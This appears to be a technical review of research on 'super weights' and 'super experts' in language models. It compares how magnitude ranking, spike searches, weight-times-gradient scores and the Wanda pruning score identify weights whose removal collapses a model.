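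The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B have a magnitude of 1.20, and deleting them had no measurable effect. In OLMo-1B, the largest weights reach only 0.83, yet deleting two weights ruined the model. Any magnitude cutoff low enough to include those two weights would also include the harmless Qwen ones.

There is no reason to expect weights in different models to share a scale. Both models use the same kind of gated feed-forward block as Llama, in which the down-projection's input Xₖ is proportional to the up-projection row uₖ. Multiplying every number in uₖ by 4 makes Xₖ four times as large. Dividing every weight in column k of the down-projection by 4 then returns each product XₖWⱼₖ to its old value. Apart from rounding, the model's predictions are unchanged, but the weights in that column are a quarter of their former size and rank lower by magnitude. Zero ablation of each of these weights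 would give the same result before and after the change.

Another measurement in the Amazon study suggests that the top candidates are often ordinary. The team changed weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by 0.0001 and compared how much the loss changed for the top five super-weight candidates in each layer and for random positions. They describe the candidates as 3 to 72 times as sensitive, but these figures are the mean ratio (3.39) and the maximum (72). The median was 1.09, so a typical candidate was about as sensitive as a random weight, and a few very sensitive ones raised the mean.

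### Method and model changed together

In their abstract, Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the damage from pruning super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs". Their evidence is five models in which deleting the largest weights had no effect, but those weights may not be super weights. To support the conclusion, they would need a model in which deleting a super weight had no effect.

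No model was tested with both methods. The five models that collapsed all had published coordinates, and the five that survived all had weights chosen by size. The table would look the same whether every surviving model contained an essential weight that magnitude ranking missed or none did. The experiment does show that a model's largest weights can be dispensable. In an appendix, the team states the narrower conclusion that high magnitude is not sufficient to identify a super weight.

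Other experiments suggest that the answer differs among the five models. Owen and colleagues zeroed massive activations where they first appear, rather than zeroing weights. On WikiText, perplexity rose from 9.07 to 6,249 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 7.26 to 18,441 in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B.

The two Llama 3.2 models depend on their massive activations, and some set of weights must produce them. In the 1B model, Mao and colleagues found that one down-projection column dominates this process, which makes an essential weight there plausible. Several weights could also produce the activations together. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin et al., 2026) reports that masking part of a critical set of neurons has little effect, while masking all of it causes a collapse. Gemma-2-9B seems less promising to search, since removing the whole spike raises its loss by only about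 0.11 nats.

Two weights per model are also too few to test magnitude ranking well. The super weight in Llama-7B is not the largest weight, so testing only the two largest might have missed it too. Subramanian and colleagues had already saved a list of the 10,000 largest weights in each model. At one second per weight, testing every weight on one list individually would take less than three hours.

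Separating method from model requires running both methods on all ten models. For each model, an experimenter would:

1. Run the spike search to the end and zero each candidate alone, then all of them together.
2. Do the same with an equal number of the largest down-projection weights, and note any that the spike search had also picked.
3. Zero random sets of the same size from the same matrices, repeating the draw many times. Some sets should contain weights about as large as the candidates but far from any spike.
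4. Use the same text, context length and numerical precision throughout, with a threshold for "essential" fixed beforehand.

If removing the spike candidates broke Qwen2.5-1.5B, but removing its largest weights or the random sets did not, magnitude ranking would have missed an essential weight. If no removal broke the model, it might still contain an essential weight that neither rule selected, but the case that language models generally have super weights would be weaker.

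The fourth step matters because the Amazon team measured perplexity for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with the weights stored at 8-bit precision to save memory. They also limited Gemma to 512 tokens of context. Depending on the rounding method, deleting a very large weight before rounding can give its neighbours a finer scale, so the test may change more than one weight. This might explain Gemma's tiny improvement. The accuracy tests used 16-bit weights and also showed no harm.

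### How the team chose the OLMo weights

Subramanian and colleagues give conflicting accounts of where the OLMo coordinates came from. In their description of the pruning experiment, they write that they found the coordinates by magnitude ranking, but in the results and the appendix they attribute them to Yu and colleagues.

How the Amazon team chose the OLMo weights affects the main conclusion. If they used magnitude ranking, then it found essential weights in two of the seven models where they tried it, and it is unreliable rather than useless. The number of weights does not settle which method they used. Yu and colleagues list two for OLMo-1B, as in the table, but four for OLMo-7B, where the Amazon team zeroed two. The Amazon team also zeroed two in every model where they certainly ranked by size.

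The OLMo models are open, so anyone can check part of this. Both published weights in OLMo-1B are in layer 1, at [1764, 1710] and [1764, 8041]. Sorting the down-projection weights by magnitude would show whether these are also the two largest. If they are, both accounts could be true.

The source of the three Llama-3-8B coordinates is also unclear. The team credits them to Yu and colleagues, but the model is not in their published directory or in the copy in Apple's *The Super Weight*. The coordinates may come from the code repository that accompanies the study. The measured collapse is real whatever their source, but another researcher would need the exact positions to repeat it.

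There are also smaller discrepancies in the reported counts. The number of models in the pruning experiment is six in one place, nine in another and ten in the table. The number of texts in the consistency test is 20 in the introduction and 1,000 in the results.

### Nine spikes in every text

Yu and colleagues used a single prompt to find their candidates with the spike method, so a different prompt might have yielded different weights. To test the method's consistency, Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 random samples from WikiText-2 and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in the down-projections for each sample.

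Nine positions appeared in all 1,000 samples. The next most frequent appeared in 63.3%, and 58 positions appeared at least once. The list settled after about 100 samples. The team writes in its discussion of limitations that it used magnitude ranking for this test. But a ranking of stored weights cannot vary with the text, so activations must have played some part.

The result supports the spike search as a repeatable way to find candidates, at least on Wikipedia articles, but it does not show that the model needs all nine weights. A list of the largest spikes will include weights even from a layer where no spike is unusually large. The nine weights are spread over layers 1 to 12 of a 16-layer model, while Yu and colleagues published only two, both in layer 1. At least seven of the nine are therefore not on the published list, and the team does not report zeroing them individually.

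Even a very large spike may be dispensable. Owen and colleagues counted an activation as massive only if it exceeded 100 and was at least 1,000 times the median. Gemma-2-9B had activations that met this standard, but removing them did little harm. Removing massive activations from Phi-4-14B raised perplexity only from 6.08 to 6.23. Shi and colleagues improved performance on several tasks by making the token that carries the massive activation less rigid, so the exact form of the spike that training produced may not be necessary.

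### Why OLMo-7B still answers questions

OLMo-7B has the largest finite Delta CE in the table but still answers 60.5% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, down from 73.3%. It keeps nearly three-quarters of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing, while OLMo-1B, with a slightly smaller Delta CE, keeps about 6%.

This is possible because the evaluation program doesn't require the model to write an answer. It calculates the model's perplexity on each answer offered and selects the answer with the lowest, so only their ranking by perplexity affects the score.

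Suppose the loss per token is 2 nats on the correct answer and 4, 5 and 6 on the wrong ones. If the ablation adds 9 nats to the correct answer and 8 to each of the others, the losses become 11, 12, 13 and 14. The correct answer is still chosen because its loss is the lowest, but the model's perplexity on it has risen from about 7 to about 60,000. The model would almost never produce that answer if it had to write one.

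Subramanian and colleagues attribute the surviving accuracy partly to this and partly to the greater capacity of a larger model. Capacity is not a convincing explanation, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are at least as large and their accuracy fell to chance on the same tests. The two published weights that the team left in place may better explain the result. All four published weights in OLMo-7B write to output 269, from layers 1, 2, 7 and 24, so the remaining two could still supply part of the same activation, which zeroing all four would test.

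*Prox* zeroed many of Gemma-3-12B's activations without deleting any weights, and the model also kept strong accuracy on other tasks even though its perplexity rose sharply. Testing OLMo-7B on a task without fixed answer choices, such as LAMBADA, would show how much usable ability remains.

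## Mixture-of-experts models: activation spikes without essential weights

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block in most or all of its layers with many smaller ones, called experts. In each of these layers, a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token through the few with the highest scores. The layer then multiplies each chosen expert's output by that expert's score and adds up the results.

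A weight inside an expert affects only the tokens routed to that expert, so it is less obvious that one weight could be essential. In September 2025, Andrew Wesel of Ceramic AI looked for such weights by adapting Yu and colleagues' code to record every expert's activations. He published the results on the company's blog, without peer review.

The code applies the spike search from the Llama-7B study with a fixed threshold. If a down-projection has both an input and an output above 50, the weight connecting them is a candidate. Every mixture-of-experts model that Wesel tested had candidates, but zeroing them made only Qwen3-MoE incoherent. Given a prompt about what to order at a noodle restaurant, the altered model produced "Oh Oh" followed by rows of asterisks. Three other models, including Moonlight, still produced coherent text.

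Wesel's evidence that the other three were unharmed is coarse. He read their output and tested them on ten questions from each subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 15,000 questions. With 570 questions in total, a score of 70% has a margin of error of nearly four points. He did not report perplexity or KL divergence. The test rules out a collapse like Llama-7B's, but not a smaller loss.

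### Why a spike can point to a harmless weight

Wesel found that some spikes appeared only with Yu and colleagues' demonstration prompt, "Apple Inc. is a worldwide tech company". They vanished when he averaged activations over 100 prompts on subjects from mathematics to sports. He used the candidates from the single prompt in the MMLU test to show that this prompt produces false candidates.

Averaging, however, can hide spikes that appear on only a few prompts. If an input reaches 400 on 10 of the 100 prompts and is zero on the rest, its average is 40, which is below the threshold. This could easily happen in a mixture-of-experts model, where the router may send only certain kinds of text to a given expert. A weight that is essential for those texts would then be left off the list. Counting how often each spike appears, as Subramanian and colleagues did for OLMo-1B, avoids this problem.

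The spike rule also doesn't account for the router's scores. If an expert's output is 100 and its score is 0.05, it adds only 5 to the main stream. A large value inside an expert can therefore have little effect on the rest of the model.

After zeroing the first candidates, Wesel repeated the search and found no more candidates, although large spikes remained. These spikes appeared at the input or the output of a down-projection, but never both. He suspects they originate elsewhere in the model. An output spike could also be the sum of many moderate products, with no single weight responsible.

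### Removing whole experts

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, had already searched for essential experts rather than essential weights. ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, accepted their study for 2026. They recorded the largest absolute value in each expert's down-projection output and called an expert a super expert if it met three conditions:

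- Its value is above the 99.5th percentile for all experts in the model.
- Its value is more than a tenth of the largest in the model.
- It is in a layer where massive activations form.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three largest values were 744, 540 and 430. The fourth was 63.5, below the cut-off of 74.4. The separation was less clear in DeepSeek-R1, where the tenth-largest value was 67.0 and the cut-off was 61.6.

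The team removed an expert by skipping it whenever the router selected it. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen experts from the same layers. The Delta CE column is calculated from the team's WikiText-2 perplexities.

| Model | Super experts removed | Perplexity, before → after | Delta CE (nats) | Perplexity with random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 1.93 | 8.70 |
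| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 0.53 | 6.32 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 0.48 | 3.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 → 5.18 | 0.44 | 3.36 |

The random removals had almost no effect, so the damage comes from these particular experts. It is still much smaller than the 5.36 nats that Llama-7B lost when a single weight was removed.

The third condition in the selection rule matters because experts near the end of a model can also produce large spikes. Wesel saw spikes in many experts in Qwen3-MoE's last layer but did not investigate them in detail. When Su and colleagues removed three such experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, perplexity rose only from 8.70 to 8.71. They found that which last-layer experts spiked depended on the input text, while the super experts stayed the same for English, Chinese, mathematics and code.

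### Removing one weight inside an expert

Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 4.7 million weights, so removing three experts deletes about 14 million. Wesel's candidates were in the same three experts: number 68 in layer 1, number 92 in layer 2 and number 82 in layer 3. Zeroing three weights made the model's text incoherent.

Su and colleagues also searched for individual weights and found one in each of these experts. The three weights connect inputs 711, 59 and 423 to output 940. With these weights removed, the model's answer to 3x + 7 = 25 began with a suggestion to subtract 7 from both sides, then repeated "Wait, no, that's not" over and over.

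Wesel concludes that a single weight can cause this failure, but both teams describe removing the weights together, and neither reports the effect of removing each one alone. Since all three write to the same output, the remaining two might partly compensate for the loss of one. The evidence therefore shows only that the three weights are essential as a set. Su and colleagues give only sample answers for this experiment, so it is also unclear how much of the 1.93 nats comes from these three weights rather than the rest of the experts.

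The same appendix also covers Llama-3.2-1B, where deleting the two largest weights had no effect in the Amazon experiment. Su and colleagues' spike search found four candidate weights in that model, all in column 1417 of layer 1's down-projection. Removing them made the model produce meaningless fragments, which suggests that magnitude ranking missed weights the model needs. However, the evidence is only one sample answer, and the team describes the removal as pruning "neurons", so they may have zeroed the whole column of 2,048 weights instead of four entries.

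### Multiple-choice answers and written answers

Without its three weights, Qwen3-MoE still scored above chance on MMLU. Wesel attributes this to the scoring method, which compared only the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. As with OLMo-7B, the correct letter can rank first among the four even if the model would almost never write it.

Su and colleagues found the same contrast after removing the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Accuracy on the full MMLU fell from 77.82% to 56.03%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 1.4%.

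For DeepSeek-R1, perplexity understates the damage. Removing ten experts raised the loss by only 0.44 nats, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.6% to 4.0%. A perplexity test supplies the correct preceding text at every position. When a model writes its own answer, however, its earlier mistakes become part of its input, and one repeated phrase can lead to another until the answer is useless.

With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 89.61% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K, and it still solved 42.38% without its super experts. Su and colleagues therefore overstate the loss when they say that the models lose their reasoning ability entirely.

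The two teams also report opposite failures. Su and colleagues found that their altered models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and suggest that super experts help a model stop where a text should end. Wesel found that removing the weights often made Qwen3-MoE end its message immediately, and suggests that they suppress the end-of-message marker. To get longer samples, he raised the temperature to 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens more likely and probably made the text stranger. The disagreement is some reason to doubt that either failure shows what the weights normally do.

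### The load-balancing hypothesis

Wesel proposes that the way developers train mixture-of-experts models usually prevents super weights from forming. During training, a load-balancing penalty discourages the router from sending too many tokens to the same experts. For every model in his sample except Qwen3, the developers calculated this penalty on each micro-batch, a small portion of the text used in one training step. Qwen3's developers calculated it over the whole batch, so the load could be uneven within a micro-batch if it evened out overall. Wesel thinks this let Qwen3's experts specialise more, leaving some abilities dependent on a single expert or weight.

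Wesel presents this as a hypothesis he hasn't tested, because testing it would require expensive training runs. Only one of the four models is an exception, so many other differences between the models could explain the result. For example, he suggests that Moonlight may lack super weights partly because its developers used a different optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts weights during training.

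A few experts can also become unusually important outside the Qwen3 family, as the super experts in Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite show. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that the router gives certain tokens very high scores for super experts despite the balancing penalty. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this happens with the first token of a text.

The penalty on uneven loads might not prevent this. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, so if the router spread a text of 4,096 tokens evenly, each expert would receive at least 32 of them. Sending every first token to the same expert would add at most one token per text to that expert's load, or about 3%. The penalty would barely increase, whether developers calculated it on a micro-batch or the whole batch.

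A model could also have a super expert without a super weight. If many weights in the expert produce its large output together, removing the whole expert would seriously damage the model, but zeroing any one weight might not. This would reconcile the two teams' findings, but nobody has shown that this is what happens.

### Whether these weights create attention sinks

Yu and colleagues reported that attention sinks survived the removal of super weights. Wesel found that removing the weights from Qwen3-MoE reduced attention to the first token, and concluded that the relationship depends on the model's architecture. Su and colleagues measured the change after removing the super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each of H attention heads, they divided the attention on the first token after removal, a′ₕ, by the attention before removal, aₕ, and calculated

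sink decay = 1 − (1/H) Σₕ (a′ₕ / aₕ)

The decay was around 90% across the layers, so a head that had put 80% of its attention on the first token would put about 8% there.

Sun and colleagues explain how a massive activation can produce a sink. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. Normalization makes tokens with massive activations look almost identical, because a few huge values dominate the rest. Their keys are therefore nearly constant, and some heads learn queries that match them.

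This may explain why removal had different effects. The part of the super activation that remained in Llama-7B could still dominate normalization, whereas removing all three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated the massive activations. Sun and colleagues also found that larger spikes do not necessarily strengthen sinks. Training a model without weight decay, which keeps weights small, raised its largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 but lowered its sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are, from 46.0% to 33.8%.

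Other evidence links sinks to massive activations in trained models. Shi and colleagues found that sinks consistently appear after the layer where the massive activation forms, and argue that the activation causes them. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces sinks to neuron 7890, whose output goes mainly to a few hidden dimensions, including 2533. The numbers 2533 and 7890 are also the coordinates of the super weight that Yu and colleagues list for Llama-2-7B.

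But models can also learn to form sinks without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained one model with a different normalization scheme. Its largest activation was only 92, yet its sink ratio was 42.0%, close to the standard model's. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another training change, V-scale, that suppresses massive activations while sinks persist. Qwen3-30B-A3B may therefore need its super experts to form sinks, even though a model trained differently would not.

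Su and colleagues attribute the damage to the model to the loss of attention sinks. Their experiment does not isolate that cause, because removing the super experts also removes the massive activations and everything else those experts contribute. Sun and colleagues almost eliminated sinks, with little effect on perplexity, by training models with gated attention, which lets each head scale its output up or down. But a model trained to rely on sinks could still fail without them. Restoring attention on the first token to its original level while keeping the super experts switched off would show how much of the damage comes from losing the sinks.

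## Three models: ranking weights by value times gradient

The spike searches choose candidates from activations and measure the loss only afterwards. Another approach uses the slope of the loss at each weight's trained value to estimate how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. One calculation covers every weight in the model. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) applied such an estimate to three models and found that zeroing a few thousand of the weights it selected could ruin the models' answers.

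### Estimating the effect of a removal

Hold the text and every other weight fixed, and treat the loss L as a function of one weight w. A Taylor expansion approximates the loss after a small change δ in the weight:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gδ + ½hδ²

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss at the trained value, and h is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes. Setting the weight to zero means δ = −w, so

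Delta CE ≈ −wg + ½w²h

If w and g are both positive, making the weight larger would raise the loss and shrinking it should lower the loss, so the first term is negative. The second term is positive wherever the loss curves upwards.

Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients during training, gives g for every weight at once. It takes about twice as much computation as the forward run that precedes it, so calculating the first term for every weight takes roughly as much computation as three forward runs, while zero ablation needs a separate run for each weight.

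The gradient also contains the information that magnitude ranking lacks. For a weight in the down-projection,

−wg = −Σᵢ (Wⱼₖ Xᵢₖ) × (∂L/∂Yᵢⱼ)

The first factor is the weight times its input, which is the weight's contribution to output j at token i. The second factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, which depends on how the later layers process it.

### Which terms each ranking keeps

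Magnitude ranking keeps only the size of w. It gives the same order as ½w²h would if every weight had the same positive curvature.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla dropped that assumption around 1990 in *Optimal Brain Damage*. They studied a network that read handwritten zip codes and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. They defined a parameter's importance as the change in the loss when it is deleted, but thought that deleting each one in turn would take far too much work, so they estimated the change with the Taylor expansion. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, where g is zero, that the effects of several deletions add up, and that terms beyond the second are negligible, which leaves ½w²h as the estimate of each parameter's importance.

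Deleting parameters in order of this score raised the training error much less than deleting them in order of magnitude. Random deletion did so much worse than magnitude that its curve would not fit on the same plot. The predicted error matched the actual error until about 800 parameters, or 30%, had been deleted, then underestimated it. Le Cun and colleagues attributed the gap to interactions between deleted parameters and to the neglected higher-order terms, which matter more for larger parameters.

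Datta and colleagues keep the other term and define a weight's Weight-Adjusted Gradient (WAG) as −wg, the first-order estimate of Delta CE. They acknowledge that earlier pruning methods used the same product. For example, in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) ranked weights in small image classifiers by the product's absolute value. They argued that g should stay in the formula because engineers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Ranking by the product alone preserved the training loss about as well as using both terms, and both methods did better than ranking by magnitude.

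In this invented example, the rankings disagree:

| Weight | w | g | h | WAG: −wg | Optimal Brain Damage: ½w²h | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.043 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.00003 | 0.002 |

Magnitude ranking puts A first, although removing it should make no difference. Optimal Brain Damage puts B first and WAG puts C first. Ranking by the size of the gradient alone would put D first, but D is so close to zero that deleting it barely changes the loss.

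The product of weight and gradient has another advantage over either factor alone. When the rescaling described earlier shrinks a down-projection column to a quarter of its size without changing the predictions, the gradients of its weights become four times as large, so wg stays the same. The curvature becomes sixteen times as large, so w²h also stays the same.

The two terms also correspond to the two ways of comparing an ablated model with the original. WAG estimates Delta CE on a particular text, so it can be negative. KL(original || ablated) is never negative and is zero when the weight has its trained value, so its slope there is zero. A small-change estimate of KL is therefore a curvature term like the one in Optimal Brain Damage, even if training stopped early.

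### Masking a few thousand weights

Datta and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B on four tasks. HumanEval asks for short Python functions, and HumanEval+ checks solutions to the same problems more strictly. The other two are GSM8K and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. The team scored written answers on all four, so a damaged model could not do well just by ranking fixed options. They had first trained the models further on material for each kind of task, so the results apply to these retrained copies, not the published models.

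For each task, the team scored all the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices, ranked them across the whole model and masked the first k, which means setting them to zero together. They compared nine selection rules, which chose the lowest, highest or largest absolute values of the weight, the gradient or the WAG score. Selecting the largest absolute weights is ordinary magnitude ranking. The largest k was two weights per million, or roughly 6,000 in Llama-3.2-3B, 8,000 in Qwen3-4B and 24,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

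In Llama-3.2-3B, masking about 1,500 weights with extreme WAG scores brought performance close to zero on most tasks. Masking the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did not consistently cause collapse across the three models. This fits the earlier control in Llama-7B, where zeroing 7,000 very large weights had little effect.

The team also printed some of Qwen3-4B's answers. With 4,000 weights masked, the model failed to write a function for the mean absolute deviation under all three WAG rules. Masking the lowest-scoring weights made it produce empty documentation strings, and masking the highest-scoring ones made it repeat the function's first lines. It wrote a correct function under the other six rules. Another test masked 8,000 weights and used a word problem in which Greg and his three siblings split $20. Masking the weights with the largest absolute WAG scores made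 the model repeat "Greg" endlessly. With the lowest-scoring weights masked, it wrote fluently but divided the money among three people instead of four. These are single examples, but they show that masking the two ends of the ranking can cause different failures.

The results show that a few thousand weights can be essential as a set. They do not identify a super weight, because the team masked the weights together. Most were in the last layers, whereas most of the known super weights are near the start of a model. In Gemma-3-12B, up to 6,665 came from the final layer alone, between a quarter and a third of the whole set. (The team gives this as 0.0003% of the layer's 224 million weights, but it is 0.003%.)

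One of the 1,500 weights masked in Llama-3.2-3B could still be responsible for the whole collapse. An experimenter could test this by masking each half of the set separately, keeping whichever half ruins the model, and repeating the split. If one weight is responsible, this would isolate it in about 11 rounds. If at some stage neither half ruins the model on its own, the damage depends on a combination of weights from both.

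It is also uncertain how widely the masked weights matter. The team calculated the gradients on each task's evaluation set and reports performance on a held-out evaluation set, but does not make clear whether the two share questions. If they do, the ranking is partly fitted to the questions that the model then fails. Calculating the scores on one set of questions and testing on another would settle this, and testing on ordinary text would show whether the damage extends beyond the task.

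### When the lowest scores also cause collapse

A positive WAG score predicts that removing a weight will raise the loss, and a negative score predicts that removing it will lower the loss. Removing the lowest-scoring weights should therefore lower the loss, but masking them also caused collapse.

Datta and colleagues' own theorem makes the conflict explicit. If each weight wᵢ becomes wᵢ(1 + εᵢ), they show that for small εᵢ

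change in loss ≈ −Σᵢ εᵢ WAGᵢ

Masking sets εᵢ to −1 for every selected weight. If the formula still held for such a large change, the loss would change by the sum of the WAG scores, which is negative for the lowest-scoring weights.

To explain the collapse, the team uses a second theorem, which identifies the most damaging small change of a given overall size. That change shrinks weights with positive scores and enlarges weights with negative ones. Masking the lowest-scoring weights shrinks weights that this change would enlarge, so the theorem cannot explain that collapse either.

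The most likely reason for the mismatch is that deleting thousands of weights is too large a change for their slopes to predict. For a set of weights, the expansion to second order is

Delta CE ≈ −Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ + ½Σᵢ wᵢ²hᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢwⱼhᵢⱼ

where hᵢⱼ measures how changing one weight alters the slope for another. A set of 1,500 weights has 1,124,250 pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that removing each weight alone would lower the loss by 0.001 nats, while each pair adds an average of 0.00001 nats. The individual effects then add up to −1.5 nats and the pairs to +11.2, so removing the whole set raises the loss by 9.7 nats. Every single-weight prediction could be correct and their sum still have the wrong sign.

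This does not explain why such harmful sets appear at both ends of the ranking. The size of the score may be more informative than its sign. Researchers often approximate the curvature h by the average squared gradient over many examples. Under this approximation, weights with a large positive or negative wg also tend to have a large ½w²h, which predicts damage whatever the sign of g. WAG would then find weights the model is sensitive to, but would not reliably show which ones help it.

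WAG predicts the loss on a supplied text, but the tests scored answers that the models wrote. The loss on the reference answers might have fallen even as the models lost the ability to write their own. That seems unlikely for a model that produces only empty documentation strings, but the experimenters could check by reporting Delta CE alongside the task scores.

A more informative test would shrink the selected weights by 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%, and record the loss each time. If the loss fell at first and then rose, the gradient would have been right for small changes but not for removing the weights entirely. Repeating the test on single weights would show how much of the error comes from interactions between pairs of weights.

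*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) describes a similar test on activations. The experiment scaled down one token's activations at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using eight worked solutions to GSM8K problems, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer. Among the cases with the largest effects, the median drop was within about 10% of the first-order prediction. A slope can therefore predict some large changes well, but the median doesn't show how large the worst errors were. The experiment also altered only one token at one layer, whereas Datta and colleagues altered thousands of weights for every token.

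Laurent and colleagues had already found that large steps were a problem in image classifiers. When they deleted weights in a single step by the curvature score, without limiting the size of the change, the loss diverged in all five repetitions. Spreading the deletions over up to 140 steps and recalculating the scores each time reduced the damage sharply. Researchers could use the same approach on the lowest-scoring weights in a language model to check whether a weight that looked harmful at first becomes useful after others are deleted.

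The estimate works best as a way to choose candidates for essential weights. *Weight Patching* (2026), for example, copies groups of weights from one version of a model into another. It uses first-order estimates to screen all the attention heads and neurons, then bases its conclusions on the exact effect of copying the weights.

### A super weight can have a small gradient

Even as a screening rule, WAG could miss a super weight. Datta and colleagues prove that the score is the slope of the loss against the logarithm of the weight's size, with the sign reversed. The score therefore measures how the loss would respond to a small percentage change in the weight.

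In Llama-7B, Yu and colleagues found that average accuracy hardly changed when they scaled the super weight to between about half and three times its trained value. If the loss is equally flat over that range, then wg and w²h are both close to zero there. The damage occurs only when the weight becomes much smaller, and neither term captures how the loss behaves at those values. Deleting the weight raises the loss by 5.36 nats, but WAG and Optimal Brain Damage might both rank it among ordinary weights.

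Accuracy can stay the same while the loss changes, so the scaling experiment does not prove that the gradient is small. The coordinates of the super weight are public, so one backward pass would be enough to find its gradient, WAG score and rank.

### Magnitude as a rule for discarding weights

Magnitude ranking works better at the bottom of the list, where engineers use it to choose weights to discard. In a 2023 pruning study, Sun and colleagues zeroed the smallest half of the weights in each main matrix of several Llama models. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 4.57 to 6.37 (0.33 nats) in Llama-2-13B and from 5.68 to 17.29 (1.11 nats) in Llama-7B. The damage to Llama-7B was serious, but it came from deleting more than three billion weights. Deleting the single super weight in the same model did nearly five times as much damage, measured in nats.

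Discarding the weights with the smallest magnitudes severely damages some models. Zeroing the smallest 20% raised the perplexity of OPT-13B from 10.13 to about 9,000 and that of Pythia-12B from 8.59 to about 200,000.

Sun and colleagues call their alternative score Wanda, for "weights and activations". It measures the size of a weight's input by its norm, the square root of the sum of squared inputs over all the tokens in a sample:

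Wanda score = |Wⱼₖ| × √(Σᵢ Xᵢₖ²)

Removing Wⱼₖ changes output j at token i by WⱼₖXᵢₖ. The Wanda score is the square root of the sum of the squares of these changes over the tokens, so for a single deletion it equals the size of the change in the matrix's output on those tokens.

Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as Optimal Brain Damage with a local goal of preserving each output of a matrix instead of the loss of the whole model. This goal removes the need for two of the older method's three simplifications. The squared error in a matrix's output is an exactly quadratic function of the weights, and its slope is zero before any deletion because the error itself is zero. The remaining simplification is the assumption that the effects of several deletions add up.

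Wanda also compares weights differently. It ranks only the weights that feed the same output and removes the same fraction from each group. Sun and colleagues tested this choice separately by removing half the weights of Llama-7B with different scores and groupings:

| Weights ranked against each other | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda score |
|---|---|---|
| All weights in a matrix | 17.29 | 7.95 |
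| Weights feeding the same output | 13.41 | 7.26 |
| Weights sharing the same input | 8.86 | 8.86 |

The two scores give identical results in the last row because weights that share an input also share its norm, so both scores rank them in the same order. Grouping weights by input closes about three-quarters of the cross-entropy gap between the usual form of magnitude ranking and Wanda. Much of the error in magnitude ranking therefore comes from comparing weights whose inputs differ greatly in size.

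Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, compared magnitude and Wanda on newer models. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 after removing different fractions of the weights:

| Model and fraction removed | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 50% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B, 20% | 64.2 | 93.8 | 286 |
| Gemma-3-1B, 30% | 64.2 | 333 | 822 |
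| Gemma-3-1B, 40% | 64.2 | 4,472 | 9,315 |
| Gemma-3-1B, 50% | 64.2 | over 1,000,000 | 34,020 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, the loss rose by 1.10 nats with Wanda and by 4.98 with magnitude. Wanda's use of the inputs probably does not account for the whole difference, because the team used one magnitude threshold for the entire model, while Wanda removed half the weights feeding each output. A single threshold can remove almost all of a layer's weights if they are small.

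In Borobia and colleagues' table, pruning Gemma-3-1B by magnitude did less damage than Wanda at 20%, 30% and 40%, and Wanda was better only once both versions of the model were useless. This contradicts their statement that Wanda was consistently better at matched levels of pruning.

### Why a good pruning rule can miss essential weights

The damage from pruning depends on the order of the weights near the cut-off and on whether any important weights fall below it. The order of the weights that remain makes no difference.

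Suppose a model has seven billion weights, three of them essential, and a ranking rule places those three just inside the top 40%. Removing the lowest-ranked half leaves all three in place, so the rule could be excellent for pruning. But an experimenter who ablated weights one at a time from the top of the ranking would go through about 2.8 billion before reaching the first essential one, which would take about 89 years at one second per weight.

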